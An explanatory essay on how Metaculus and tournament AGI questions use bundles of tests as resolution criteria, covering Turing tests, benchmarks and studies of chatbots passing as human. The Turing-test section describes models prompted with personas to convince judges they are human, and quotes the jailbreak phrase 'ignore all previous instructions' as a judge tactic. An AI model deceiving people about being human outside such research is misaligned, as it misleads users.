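# Bundles of Tests as Resolution Criteria for AGI Forecasting Questions

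## What a bundled AGI question asks and how it is settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasting platforms, websites where many people assign probabilities to future events, have hosted questions about its arrival for years. The two best-known are on Metaculus. Each defines AGI by four tests and asks when a single AI system will first pass all of them. Such a set of tests is a bundle, and each test, with its pass mark and conditions, is a component. The question about "weakly general AI" uses the easier set, the weak bundle, and the question about "general AI" uses the harder one, the strong bundle.

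### How a forecasting question works

A question has a headline and resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how, and on what date, the platform settles it. Any Metaculus user can suggest a question, which opens to forecasters after moderation. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster enters one probability. For a question about a date, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, for example a quarter before 2029, a quarter between 2029 and 2034, and the rest later. The platform combines these forecasts and publishes a community median, the date with half of the combined probability on either side. A median of 2033 means that the community thinks the event is about as likely to come before 2033 as after it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put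 the Metaculus median for AGI at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026.

Platforms also score forecasts, which is the main difference from an opinion poll. Some run as markets, where a good forecast earns money or tokens. Metaculus awards points. The Brier score, a common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really believe. Rules for date questions follow the same principle and reward probability placed on or near the true date.

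No one can score a forecast until a resolver declares the outcome. The resolver is the person, committee or platform staff who decide whether and when events have met the question's criteria. If the question is whether it will rain in Oxford tomorrow, the resolver can look up a weather station's readings, but there is no equivalent measurement to look up for AGI.

### Why "AGI" cannot serve as a criterion

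Sarma and colleagues say that a platform cannot cleanly resolve "reaching AGI", and they list several definitions in use. Under one, AGI is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Others require the automation of AI research itself, or economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A resolver given only the word "AGI" would have to pick among these, and the choice can move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

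The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in a 2026 essay that these differences used to be easier to ignore. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, a system might have satisfied all the definitions at roughly the same time. Real systems turned out to be far better at some things than at others, so they may satisfy different definitions at widely separated dates. Toner points out that serious people had claimed the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, called GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". When opinion is this divided, a resolver could defend either verdict, and forecasters would mostly be predicting the resolver's own view of what counts as AGI.

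The solution is operationalization, which means replacing a concept with conditions that different observers can check and agree on. One way is to name a judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise with 169 forecasters. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier tournaments) put the chance at 20.5% by 2050, while the experts put it at 45.5%. Such a question is easy to settle as long as Bostrom is willing and able to give an opinion.

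A bundle relies on tests, several of which are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare systems. People who disagree about whether a machine understands anything can still agree that it scored 91% on a benchmark.

Sarma and colleagues note that concrete criteria are necessarily narrower than the idea behind them. Because narrower targets are easier to hit, they expect forecasting platforms to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. That seems right for most of the components, but less obviously right for the strong bundle as a whole, which includes a task requiring robot hands that several of the rival definitions leave out. A system could take over most office work without meeting the criteria for the strong bundle.

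### The two bundles

Most of the tests existed long before the questions. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges try to expose the machine and the humans try to prove themselves human. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers need knowledge of the world to interpret. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives a classic example, in which the pronoun is "they": "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The SAT is an admissions exam for American universities. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. In the model-car task, a robot builds a scale model from a kit by following the instructions. MMLU (Massive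 Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. APPS is a benchmark of programming problems that uses automatic tests to check whether a system's code works.

The online explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* paraphrases both bundles side by side. The table adds pass marks and conditions from fuller quotations of the questions.

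| Bundle | Component | Pass mark | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes reliably; no percentage | The standard comes from the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test contest |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | 90% or more | A robust version, such as the Winogrande data set or a comparable one on which humans also score at least 90% |
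| Weak | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of that year's human students (a score of 600 in 2016) | The full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, from images of the pages alone; in some versions, fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explores all 24 rooms | Learns the game from the screen and the standard controls, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |
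| Strong | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Passes; no percentage | Participants can send text, images and audio files; judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions that might unmask the machine |
| Strong | Model-car assembly | Assembles a 1:8 scale model car | Works autonomously, with suitable actuators (the moving parts of a robot) and instructions that a human could read; meant as a sign of general robotic ability |
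| Strong | MMLU | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average | Multiple-choice questions |
| Strong | APPS | At least 90% | Interview-level problems, with a single attempt at each |

The pass mark for Winograd schemas has a precedent. According to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), a program needed 90% accuracy to claim the $25,000 prize at the first Winograd Schema Challenge in 2016.

The two questions also use different human standards. The weak bundle consists of tasks that a typical college-educated human could easily complete. Tasks in the strong bundle need only be possible for at least some humans, so the machine is compared with people who are good at each task.

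People quote different versions of these criteria, and the most important difference concerns the SAT. Some versions allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and permit other mathematics problems as long as they are arguably distinct from SAT exams. Other versions, including the paraphrase in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, have no such limit. A resolver who applies the limit needs to know what the developer trained on, rather than just the score.

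The Loebner component varies too. The same explainer describes the Silver Prize as requiring a system to convince judges that the human is the AI. This makes sense if the judge talks to one human and one machine and has to say which is the machine, so the program wins when the judge picks the human. Judges at past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, and Metaculus administrators concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much harder than fooling a casual visitor.

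At least one summary of the strong bundle gives the coding requirement as 90% on APPS, without the words "interview-level". APPS also contains competition problems, so the summary, read literally, sets a higher bar. Some quotations of the weak question present the four tests as the definition of "an artificial general intelligence", while the copy in Matuschak's notes defines only an "AI system". The tests are the same in both, but only the first wording commits the platform to the view that any system that passes them is AGI.

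The 2022 tournament also used a bundle, which borrows from both Metaculus bundles but leaves out the robot requirement. As Hadshar reproduces it, the question was about the first unified AI system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields and solve interview-level APPS problems with high competency, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The survey had more respondents and did not reward accuracy, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, it seems very unlikely that the forecasters regarded the bundle and the definition as the same event.

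### One system, and three routes to a date

Both Metaculus questions contain a unified-system clause, which requires a single integrated system to meet every component. Matuschak's notes include both wordings. For the weak bundle, the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the video game. The strong bundle's examples are explaining its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, and reporting progress and identifying objects during the model assembly. Both versions say the clause is meant to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for these tasks, not to test introspection.

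Because of the clause, forecasters have to estimate the first day on which a single system has passed all four tests. That day may come well after every test has been passed by one system or another. Suppose one company's model passes the Turing test, MMLU and APPS, and another company's robot builds the car a month later. Every test has then been passed, but the question stays open because no single system has passed all four.

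Evidence also has to be public before a resolver can act on it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its later deployment and its effects on society. A bundled question is about the first of these, but it can be resolved only on what outsiders can see. The tournament's wording required the system to be "trained, tested, and publicly known of".

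Accounts of the strong question describe three ways to resolve it: someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, the developers credibly state that their system can meet them, or a small committee votes, which gives the platform a way to end a dispute. The second route is more permissive than the table of pass marks suggests, because a company could in principle resolve the question with a credible statement without ever testing its system on the model-car kit.

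### What the writer and the resolver have to decide

The writer of a bundled question must first choose tests, guessing which will still be informative years later. A benchmark can become saturated, which means leading systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The resolver then has to judge each component separately. For a Turing test, this means deciding whether the judges were good enough and tried hard enough. Results on Winograd schemas and SAT exams can be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data included test questions or answers. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, someone has to count the hours of play and decide what counts as learning the game from the screen. MMLU and APPS scores depend on who ran the benchmark and how. The verdict on the model car depends on how much human help is allowed before the system no longer counts as autonomous.

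After reaching a verdict on each component, the resolver checks that all the verdicts apply to the same system. The Metaculus questions use an all-of rule, under which a question resolves only when every component is met. A question writer could instead choose a k-of-n rule, which requires only a stated number of the components, such as three out of four. Under either rule, people can still disagree about whether a system that passed every test would be generally intelligent. A more practical problem for the resolver is that nobody may ever run one of the tests. Anyone reading the community median also has to work out whether forecasters were predicting the event in the criteria or the one in the headline.

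## Choosing the tests

### Who wrote the two questions

Footnotes in *Barnettian AGI*, a forum discussion of competing AGI definitions, credit the weak question to a Metaculus user named Anthony and the strong one to Matthew Barnett. "Anthony" is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, a theoretical physicist who co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Barnett is an AI forecaster who later worked at the research group Epoch AI.

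Aguirre told the podcaster Filan (2025) that he started Metaculus partly to help the institute plan, and that its forecasts had been of "surprisingly little" use. He said that once everyone agrees on exactly what event a question describes, hardly any decision depends on whether its probability is 70% or 80%. He found more value in the earlier work of breaking something people want to understand into concrete events that will either happen or not. He made an exception for AGI, where he thinks a median of 2030 rather than 2035 makes a real difference to what people in AI safety think about.

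This explains why Aguirre would want a list of checkable events, but not why he picked these four. The best evidence of his reasons is the criteria themselves, whose tasks are so different that a program built for one would not help with the others.

Barnett's motives are a little clearer. In an October 2020 comment on Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020), Matthew van der Merwe warned that the Metaculus criteria were quite different from the usual meanings of AGI, and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read them. Jacob Pfau agreed, and replied that he had been helping with "Matt Barnett's new question", which was still open for feedback. This was probably the strong question. If so, Barnett wrote it at least partly in response to the complaint that the weak bundle was too far from AGI, and other forecasters helped draft it.

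Pfau also thought that without *Montezuma's Revenge*, the weak question would be nowhere near a test of AGI. The strong bundle has no video game, or any other component that requires a system to learn an unfamiliar task by practising it.

### What each test covered, and how hard it looked

Both bundles include a conversation test, the broadest component because a judge can ask about anything. Aguirre defends the Turing test on these grounds in a footnote to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A short chat with an ordinary person shows only that the machine can pass casually as human, but he argues that a highly adversarial test, such as one where experts compare the machine with another expert, can probe almost any human ability. Even the easier version looked distant in early 2020. The Loebner contest gave a bronze award each year to the most human-like program, but no program had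 ever won the Silver Prize.

Winograd schemas were the bundle's test of common sense. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, who introduced the Winogrande data set in 2019, reported that AI had scored 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, which would have met the pass mark before the question existed. They suspected that systems were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording, so they built a larger set and filtered out sentences with such patterns. On Winogrande, the best system scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for humans. This is presumably why the weak question asks for a "robust" version.

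The SAT component tested mathematics and the ability to read the exam pages, since the system had to work from images of them, including diagrams and formulas. In 2019 Mark Hopkins and colleagues ran a contest on questions from SAT mathematics practice exams, and the best entry answered 45% correctly. Those entrants received the questions mostly as text, which is easier than working from images.

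*Montezuma's Revenge* tested whether a system could quickly learn something new. The game gives almost no points until the player has completed a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. By 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI had a program that beat the average human score and occasionally finished the first level. The time limit was a much bigger obstacle than the 24 rooms. The program needed about two billion frames of play, roughly 90 times the 21.6 million frames in the weak question's 100 hours at 60 frames a second.

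The strong bundle replaced these with tests that AI systems were further from passing. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, was about a month old when Pfau mentioned Barnett's draft. Its creators, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, averaged 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best system they tested reached 48.9%. GPT-3's scores also varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, so the requirement of 75% in every subject looked at least as hard to meet as the 90% average.

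APPS looked even harder. When Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues released it in May 2021, no model they tested fully solved even 1% of the interview-level problems. The model car test, which represents manual work, was not a benchmark and had no scores for comparison. No robot had done anything like it from a human-readable manual.

When the tests were chosen, the gap to the pass mark was about 11 percentage points for Winogrande and about 89 for APPS. Such gaps are a poor guide to how soon AI will pass a test. By the spring of 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described all four tasks in the weak bundle as almost solved.

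### Changes after forecasting began

The weak question was originally about AGI itself. The copy that van der Merwe quoted in October 2020 defines "an artificial general intelligence". In spring 2022, a forum post still reported the question's median, then 2036, as the date of the first AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament that cites a forecast from January 2023, calls it the "Metaculus weak AGI question". Metaculus therefore probably adopted the "weakly general" title in 2022 or 2023.

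The question was probably retitled because readers kept taking the headline at face value. In one forum exchange, a reader had treated the weak bundle as a forecast of fully general AI. Another user pointed out the error, said others had made it before, and partly blamed Metaculus for letting the headline diverge from the criteria. The new title may change the forecasts even though the conditions are the same, because some people predict the headline rather than the criteria.

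The versions without the limit on SAT exams in the training data are most likely abridged rather than revised. The limit was in the October 2020 copy, and forum users were still quoting it in 2024.

The criteria for the programming component, however, must have changed while people were forecasting. The weak question's median in 2020 was as early as 2032, so the RAND report's figure of about 2070 for that year almost certainly belongs to the strong question, which means people were forecasting on it before APPS existed. The 2022 tournament seems to have borrowed its APPS component from Metaculus. If it did, the change came between May 2021 and the middle of 2022. It is unclear who made the change, and whether APPS replaced an earlier programming test or was a new component. The obvious reason for choosing APPS is that it was the first large programming benchmark with automatic grading and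 problems at several levels of difficulty.

The effect on existing forecasts depends on whether the change added a test or replaced one. Under an all-of rule, the chance that a system has met four components by some date can't exceed the chance that it has met three of them. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance that one system would pass the other three tests by 2035, and thought that such a system would have an 80% chance of also passing APPS by then. Adding APPS should lower the forecast to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. An added component can only delay the resolution date or leave it unchanged, while a replacement can move it either way, depending on whether the new test is harder than the old one.

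However, someone who entered 40% before the change and never came back still has 40% on record, now for a different event. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in the community median, so the error fades, but a graph of the median since 2020 still covers at least two versions of the question. This affects how to interpret the median's fall from about 2070 to about 2033. If the change made the bundle harder, it cannot explain any of that fall, and forecasters' views moved even more than the graph shows. If APPS was easier than what came before it, some of the fall may come from the change in criteria. The change is also unfair to early forecasters, who will gain or lose points on a condition they never saw.

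A writer can avoid all this by leaving the old question alone and opening a new one, as Barnett later did. In a comment reproduced in *Barnettian AGI*, he called his earlier criteria "out of date" and pointed to a new question that he considered clearer and more thorough. The new question replaces the bundle with a single adversarial Turing test of at least two hours, in which all the judges and human participants are experts on how contemporary AI fails. It also sets a numerical pass mark, which the strong bundle's conversation test lacks. Opening a new question preserves the old record, but it divides forecasters between two questions, and the new one starts with no history.

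### The choices a question writer faces

Precise tests have a drawback. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021), an AI forecaster at the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that people hesitate to bet on near-term events because they fear "losing on a technicality". They may be right about the big picture but wrong about how it translates into one measurable result. Every component in a bundle carries that risk. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes an online thread that collected forecasts for "human-level AGI" but barely defined the term. It reports that this "worked surprisingly well", though the thread was meant to compare people's beliefs and reasoning, not to score forecasts.

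#### A fixed data set or "a comparable test"

When a question names a specific data set, as the strong question does with MMLU and APPS, forecasters know exactly what they are predicting and the resolver has little to interpret. The disadvantage is that contamination gets worse over the years, and any flaws researchers discover later stay in the criteria.

The weak question is looser, since it accepts comparable data sets and any Turing test of the Silver Prize type. This turned out to be wise, because the Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and a question that required the actual prize could no longer resolve. However, someone has to decide what counts as comparable, and forecasters have to guess what that person will accept. The SAT component is a compromise that fixes the period of the exam but not the particular paper. Later redesigns of the exam therefore don't affect the question, but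 the eligible papers are old and have had years to circulate.

#### A human percentile or a raw score

A percentile adjusts for difficulty. If one year's SAT is harder, the score at the 75th percentile drops, so the comparison with students stays the same. A percentile also has an obvious meaning, unlike "600 points". But it depends on who sat the exam, which reflects college admissions policy as much as mathematical ability. Aguirre later argued in *Keep the Future Human* that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level". A writer who uses a percentile therefore has to say which humans it refers to.

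Raw scores are easier to check, but interpreting them requires a human reference. The Winograd component includes one in its condition on human scores. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each working in their own field, would average 89.8%. The strong bundle's 90% threshold is very close to that estimate, though the question states it without a human comparison.

#### Easy tasks or expert tasks

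Easy tasks are useful for ruling systems out, because a system that fails at something most adults can do is plainly missing something. Passing them proves less, since a system may manage a few easy tasks and little else. Failing an expert task also proves less, because most people would fail it too. The main post in *Barnettian AGI* objects that the vast majority of living humans could pass almost none of the AGI tests in circulation, and argues that a standard we cannot meet ourselves is too narrow. It favors a "maximally inclusive test" that most people could pass.

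Neither bundle fully meets its own standard. The weak bundle is supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, but it requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition three-quarters of test takers fall below. The strong bundle's tasks need only be possible for some humans, but Aguirre notes that no individual could plausibly score around 90% across all of MMLU's subjects, so its academic component would take a panel of specialists.

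The difficulty remains if real jobs replace the tests. In the same post, a professor suggested that an AGI should be able to do more than half of all human jobs, and the author replied that no living person could. One reader disagreed, and expected to manage it with about three weeks of training for each job and a command of every language, because so many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly workers. Another reader thought this was probably right for the jobs held by half of all workers, but not for half of all distinct occupations. A question writer would have to choose between these two measures, which differ greatly in difficulty.

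#### Tests that others already run or tests that someone must stage

AI developers and researchers publish benchmark results for their own reasons, so components such as MMLU cost the platform nothing and produce regular evidence. But developers have an incentive to train towards any score that customers and rivals compare, which weakens popular benchmarks as tests. A two-hour adversarial Turing test or a model-car assembly is much harder to prepare for by narrow training, and it comes closer to testing abilities that multiple-choice questions miss. However, someone has to recruit the judges or buy the robot, and the company with the best system may have no interest in doing either. The weak bundle's game component falls between these two kinds of test. Researchers have used *Montezuma's Revenge* as a benchmark, but usually with far more than 100 hours of play, so a published success might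 not count.

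## Judging the Turing test component

The weak bundle takes its conversation standard from a contest that no longer runs. The strong bundle specifies a two-hour adversarial test, but not the number of judges or the percentage who must be fooled. A resolver has to fill in these gaps, and the outcome depends heavily on how they do it. In some recent experiments people could not tell language models from humans, while in others they identified the machine almost every time.

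### Four sets of rules

The Loebner Prize ran from 1991 to 2019. Its founder, Hugh Loebner, offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in text, as the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported. The gold medal, worth $100,000, also required the program to look and sound like a person. No program won silver or gold, only the annual bronze award.

By 2018 the contest had two stages. In the first, the organisers asked every program the same 20 questions, with no follow-ups, and scored the answers. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the results. A program called Aidan scored 2 for returning a greeting, but 0 for replying "really, tell me more" when the organisers asked if they could record the conversation. In the second stage, which was much harder, four programs, four humans and four judges took part in four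 rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one human by instant message, and could ask anything.

The 2019 contest, unlike earlier ones, had no panel of judges. AISB, the AI society that had organised the prize since 2014, made it part of a public event in Swansea, where the chatbot Mitsuku won for the fifth time (AISB, 2019). The weak question presumably refers to the older format, because it requires a program to fool half the judges.

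*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives much fuller rules for a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

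The fourth protocol is the only test in Matthew Barnett's later Metaculus question. Barnett calls it a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test". Experts on AI serve as both judges and human participants. Their goal is to make the machine lose, and under Barnett's criteria they collectively fail if it passes.

| Protocol | Length | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Silver Prize, 2018 format | 25 minutes for each pairing of a program and a human | Four | Chat with the judge alongside the program | Fools at least half the judges |
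| Strong bundle | Two hours | No set number; have instructions to ask difficult questions | Try to prove themselves human | None stated |
| Barnett's later question | At least two consecutive hours | No set number; all experts on current AI | Also experts; try to prove themselves human | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, whom a committee selects | Three strangers to the judges; respond in as human a way as possible | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank matches or beats two of the three humans |

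Protocols that share a two-hour figure can still involve very different amounts of questioning. Under Kurzweil's rules, three judges each question the machine for two hours, for a total of six. Barnett's wording requires the AI to communicate "with judges" for two hours, so several judges could apparently share one session. A Loebner judge had to divide 25 minutes between two conversations, so each program got about 12 minutes with that judge.

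### Why fooling half the judges is a noisy standard

If a program imitates people so well that each of the four Loebner judges can only guess, each judge has a 1/2 chance of picking the wrong candidate, and the 16 possible combinations of verdicts are equally likely. The program fools no judges in one combination and exactly one judge in four. In the other 11, it fools at least two judges, which is enough for a silver medal. Even a perfect imitator therefore has only an 11/16 chance of winning the medal, or about 69%.

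The rule also errs in the other direction. A program with only a 1/4 chance of fooling each judge has a 26% chance of fooling at least two of the four. A single contest is therefore poor evidence either way, so "reliably" in the weak question has to mean more than one win.

It can't sensibly mean winning every time, though, because a perfect imitator would win three contests in a row only 32% of the time. Pooling the 12 verdicts from three contests would catch bad programs better, since the program that fools a quarter of judges would reach six out of 12 only about 5% of the time. But a perfect imitator would reach six only 61% of the time, which is worse than its chance in a single contest. The pass mark equals a perfect imitator's average score, so adding judges can't make it pass reliably.

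Collecting more verdicts and slightly lowering the pass threshold would fix this. If a program had to fool at least 40 of 100 judges, a perfect imitator would pass 98% of the time and the weaker program less than 0.1% of the time.

Barnett's rule achieves something similar by adding humans. Barnett's example has five human participants, and the AI passes if at least half the judges choose a human as their best guess for the impostor. Judges facing a perfect imitator can only guess, so each would choose a human five times out of six, and with four judges the AI would pass 98% of the time. But the rule is lenient towards machines that judges can partly detect, because the AI still passes if half the judges correctly identify it, which is three times the rate expected by chance. With only one human, Barnett's rule becomes the Loebner rule, so a question writer who adopts it should fix the number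 of humans as well as the percentage.

### The GPT-4.5 study

The strongest published evidence of a machine passing is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. A typical conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side.

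The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The plainer one told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers also delayed the models' replies in proportion to the length of the messages. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

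| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%. On its own, this rule would be generous, because any machine would pass if inattentive judges chose at random. ELIZA's low score shows that these judges did better than chance. GPT-4.5 also did better than the rule requires, since judges in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

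In a forum discussion of the study *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter at first refused to call the result a pass without the stricter conditions of a Metaculus question. Another replied with Turing's 1950 statement that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and the first conceded. The first commenter didn't need to concede, because those figures come from a separate prediction about computers around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. Turing's actual criterion was whether an interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. The weak question also refers to the Loebner Prize, so his prediction about timing doesn't settle it.

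### Longer games and more careful judges

A reader who reanalysed the study's public transcripts suspected that the time limit explained much of the result. In that analysis, humans started to beat GPT-4.5 once they had sent seven or eight replies. The model answered about three times as fast as people, and a good share of its wins came against human witnesses who said little or nothing useful.

Length may not have been the cause, though this was a reasonable suspicion. In a five-minute game, a long exchange usually means the human typed quickly and took the task seriously, and judges would recognise such a person more easily in an exchange of any length. Jones and Bergen found no significant overall relationship between the number of messages and the judges' accuracy.

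They then tested the objection directly, with 205 Prolific workers and games that always lasted 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 from each side, well beyond the point at which humans won in the reanalysis. Judges still chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, and the number of messages made no difference. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so it is unclear whether the longer games or the change of model caused the drop from 76% to 59% among Prolific workers.

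Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which set no time limit. Interrogators in a New Zealand laboratory correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking 14 minutes on average. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 of those games, so the machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison between the two.

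Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter limits may explain the earlier passes. Their data give this little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and prompt seems at least as likely an explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers prompted it to use formal language, in answers of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. That is a strange way for a student to chat, and very different from the persona that worked for GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues think the result may carry over to other language models, but it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

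Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave the same model two versions of the test. In the simple version, a person chatted in a single window for two minutes and then guessed whether the partner was human. The enhanced version lasted five minutes, put a human and the AI side by side, began with a quiz on the instructions, and paid a bonus to both the judge and the human witness if the judge got the answer right. The model passed the simple version and failed the enhanced one. So many things changed at once that the experiment can't show which of them mattered, but the bonus looks important for adversarial tests because it gives the human witness a reason to try.

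Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a score above 50% is itself a sign of a faulty experiment, since no machine should be more human than a human. This goes too far, because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine playing a well-chosen character can fit their idea of a person better than a bored undergraduate does. The argument is still a fair warning about the human witnesses, and when the machine wins 73% of the time, a resolver should check how hard they were trying.

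Research of this kind is spreading to other countries. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finland, and raises the question of whether the same model would pass in other social settings. The choice of judges is a bigger gap, because none of these experiments comes close to the expert panel that Barnett requires. Jones and Bergen used students and online workers, and Rahimov and colleagues recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Temtsin and colleagues kept computer science and philosophy students out of their machine games because Turing had said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Jones and Bergen call for tests with expert judges and for sessions of an hour or more.

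### Does the study satisfy the weak bundle?

On the numbers alone, GPT-4.5 meets the criterion. If four judges each had a 73% chance of choosing it as the human, it would fool at least two of them 94% of the time. The five-minute limit is not a decisive objection, because Loebner rounds ranged from five to 25 minutes and there was another pass in the 15-minute games.

The obstacle is that the Metaculus administrators read the criterion as calling for "reasonably well informed judges" and ruling out people with "no or very little domain knowledge". They did not say how much knowledge is enough, or whether judges need to know about chatbots in particular.

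The contest's history doesn't entirely support the administrators' reading. Shieber (1994), a referee at the first contest, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers advertised for judges in a newspaper and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge had about seven minutes per conversation, on a topic announced in advance, and the rules forbade "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human, although computer experts could easily see through it. So a "Loebner-type" test could mean something close to what Jones and Bergen ran. But the topic limits and the ban on trickery were meant to give the programs a chance, and the silver medal wasn't offered under those conditions in 1991. The administrators' reading fits the later contests better.

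The evidence is mixed on whether informed judges would have done better against GPT-4.5. In both the five-minute and the 15-minute games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. However, the judges reported their own knowledge, and the samples probably included few specialists. In an earlier experiment on a public website (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*), judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI.

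How the judges spent their time also counts against the claim. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make the model drop its role, were the most accurate. It is unclear whether these tactics work in themselves or skilled judges happened to choose them, but an informed judge would try them early on either way. In the forum discussion, the commenter who wanted stricter conditions had tried the public version of the test and identified the human in two questions, by asking how many words were in the sentence. The machine answered eight and repeated that answer after claiming to recount, while the human said nine and sounded annoyed.

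The study does not meet the weak bundle's Turing test component as the administrators read it, though it arguably does under a literal reading of "Loebner-type". The two readings give different results because of who the judges were, and researchers could cheaply test how much that matters by repeating the 15-minute games with judges who have practised against chatbots. A separate problem is what a resolver should do if nobody holds a qualifying contest.

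### Refusals, excess ability and disguise

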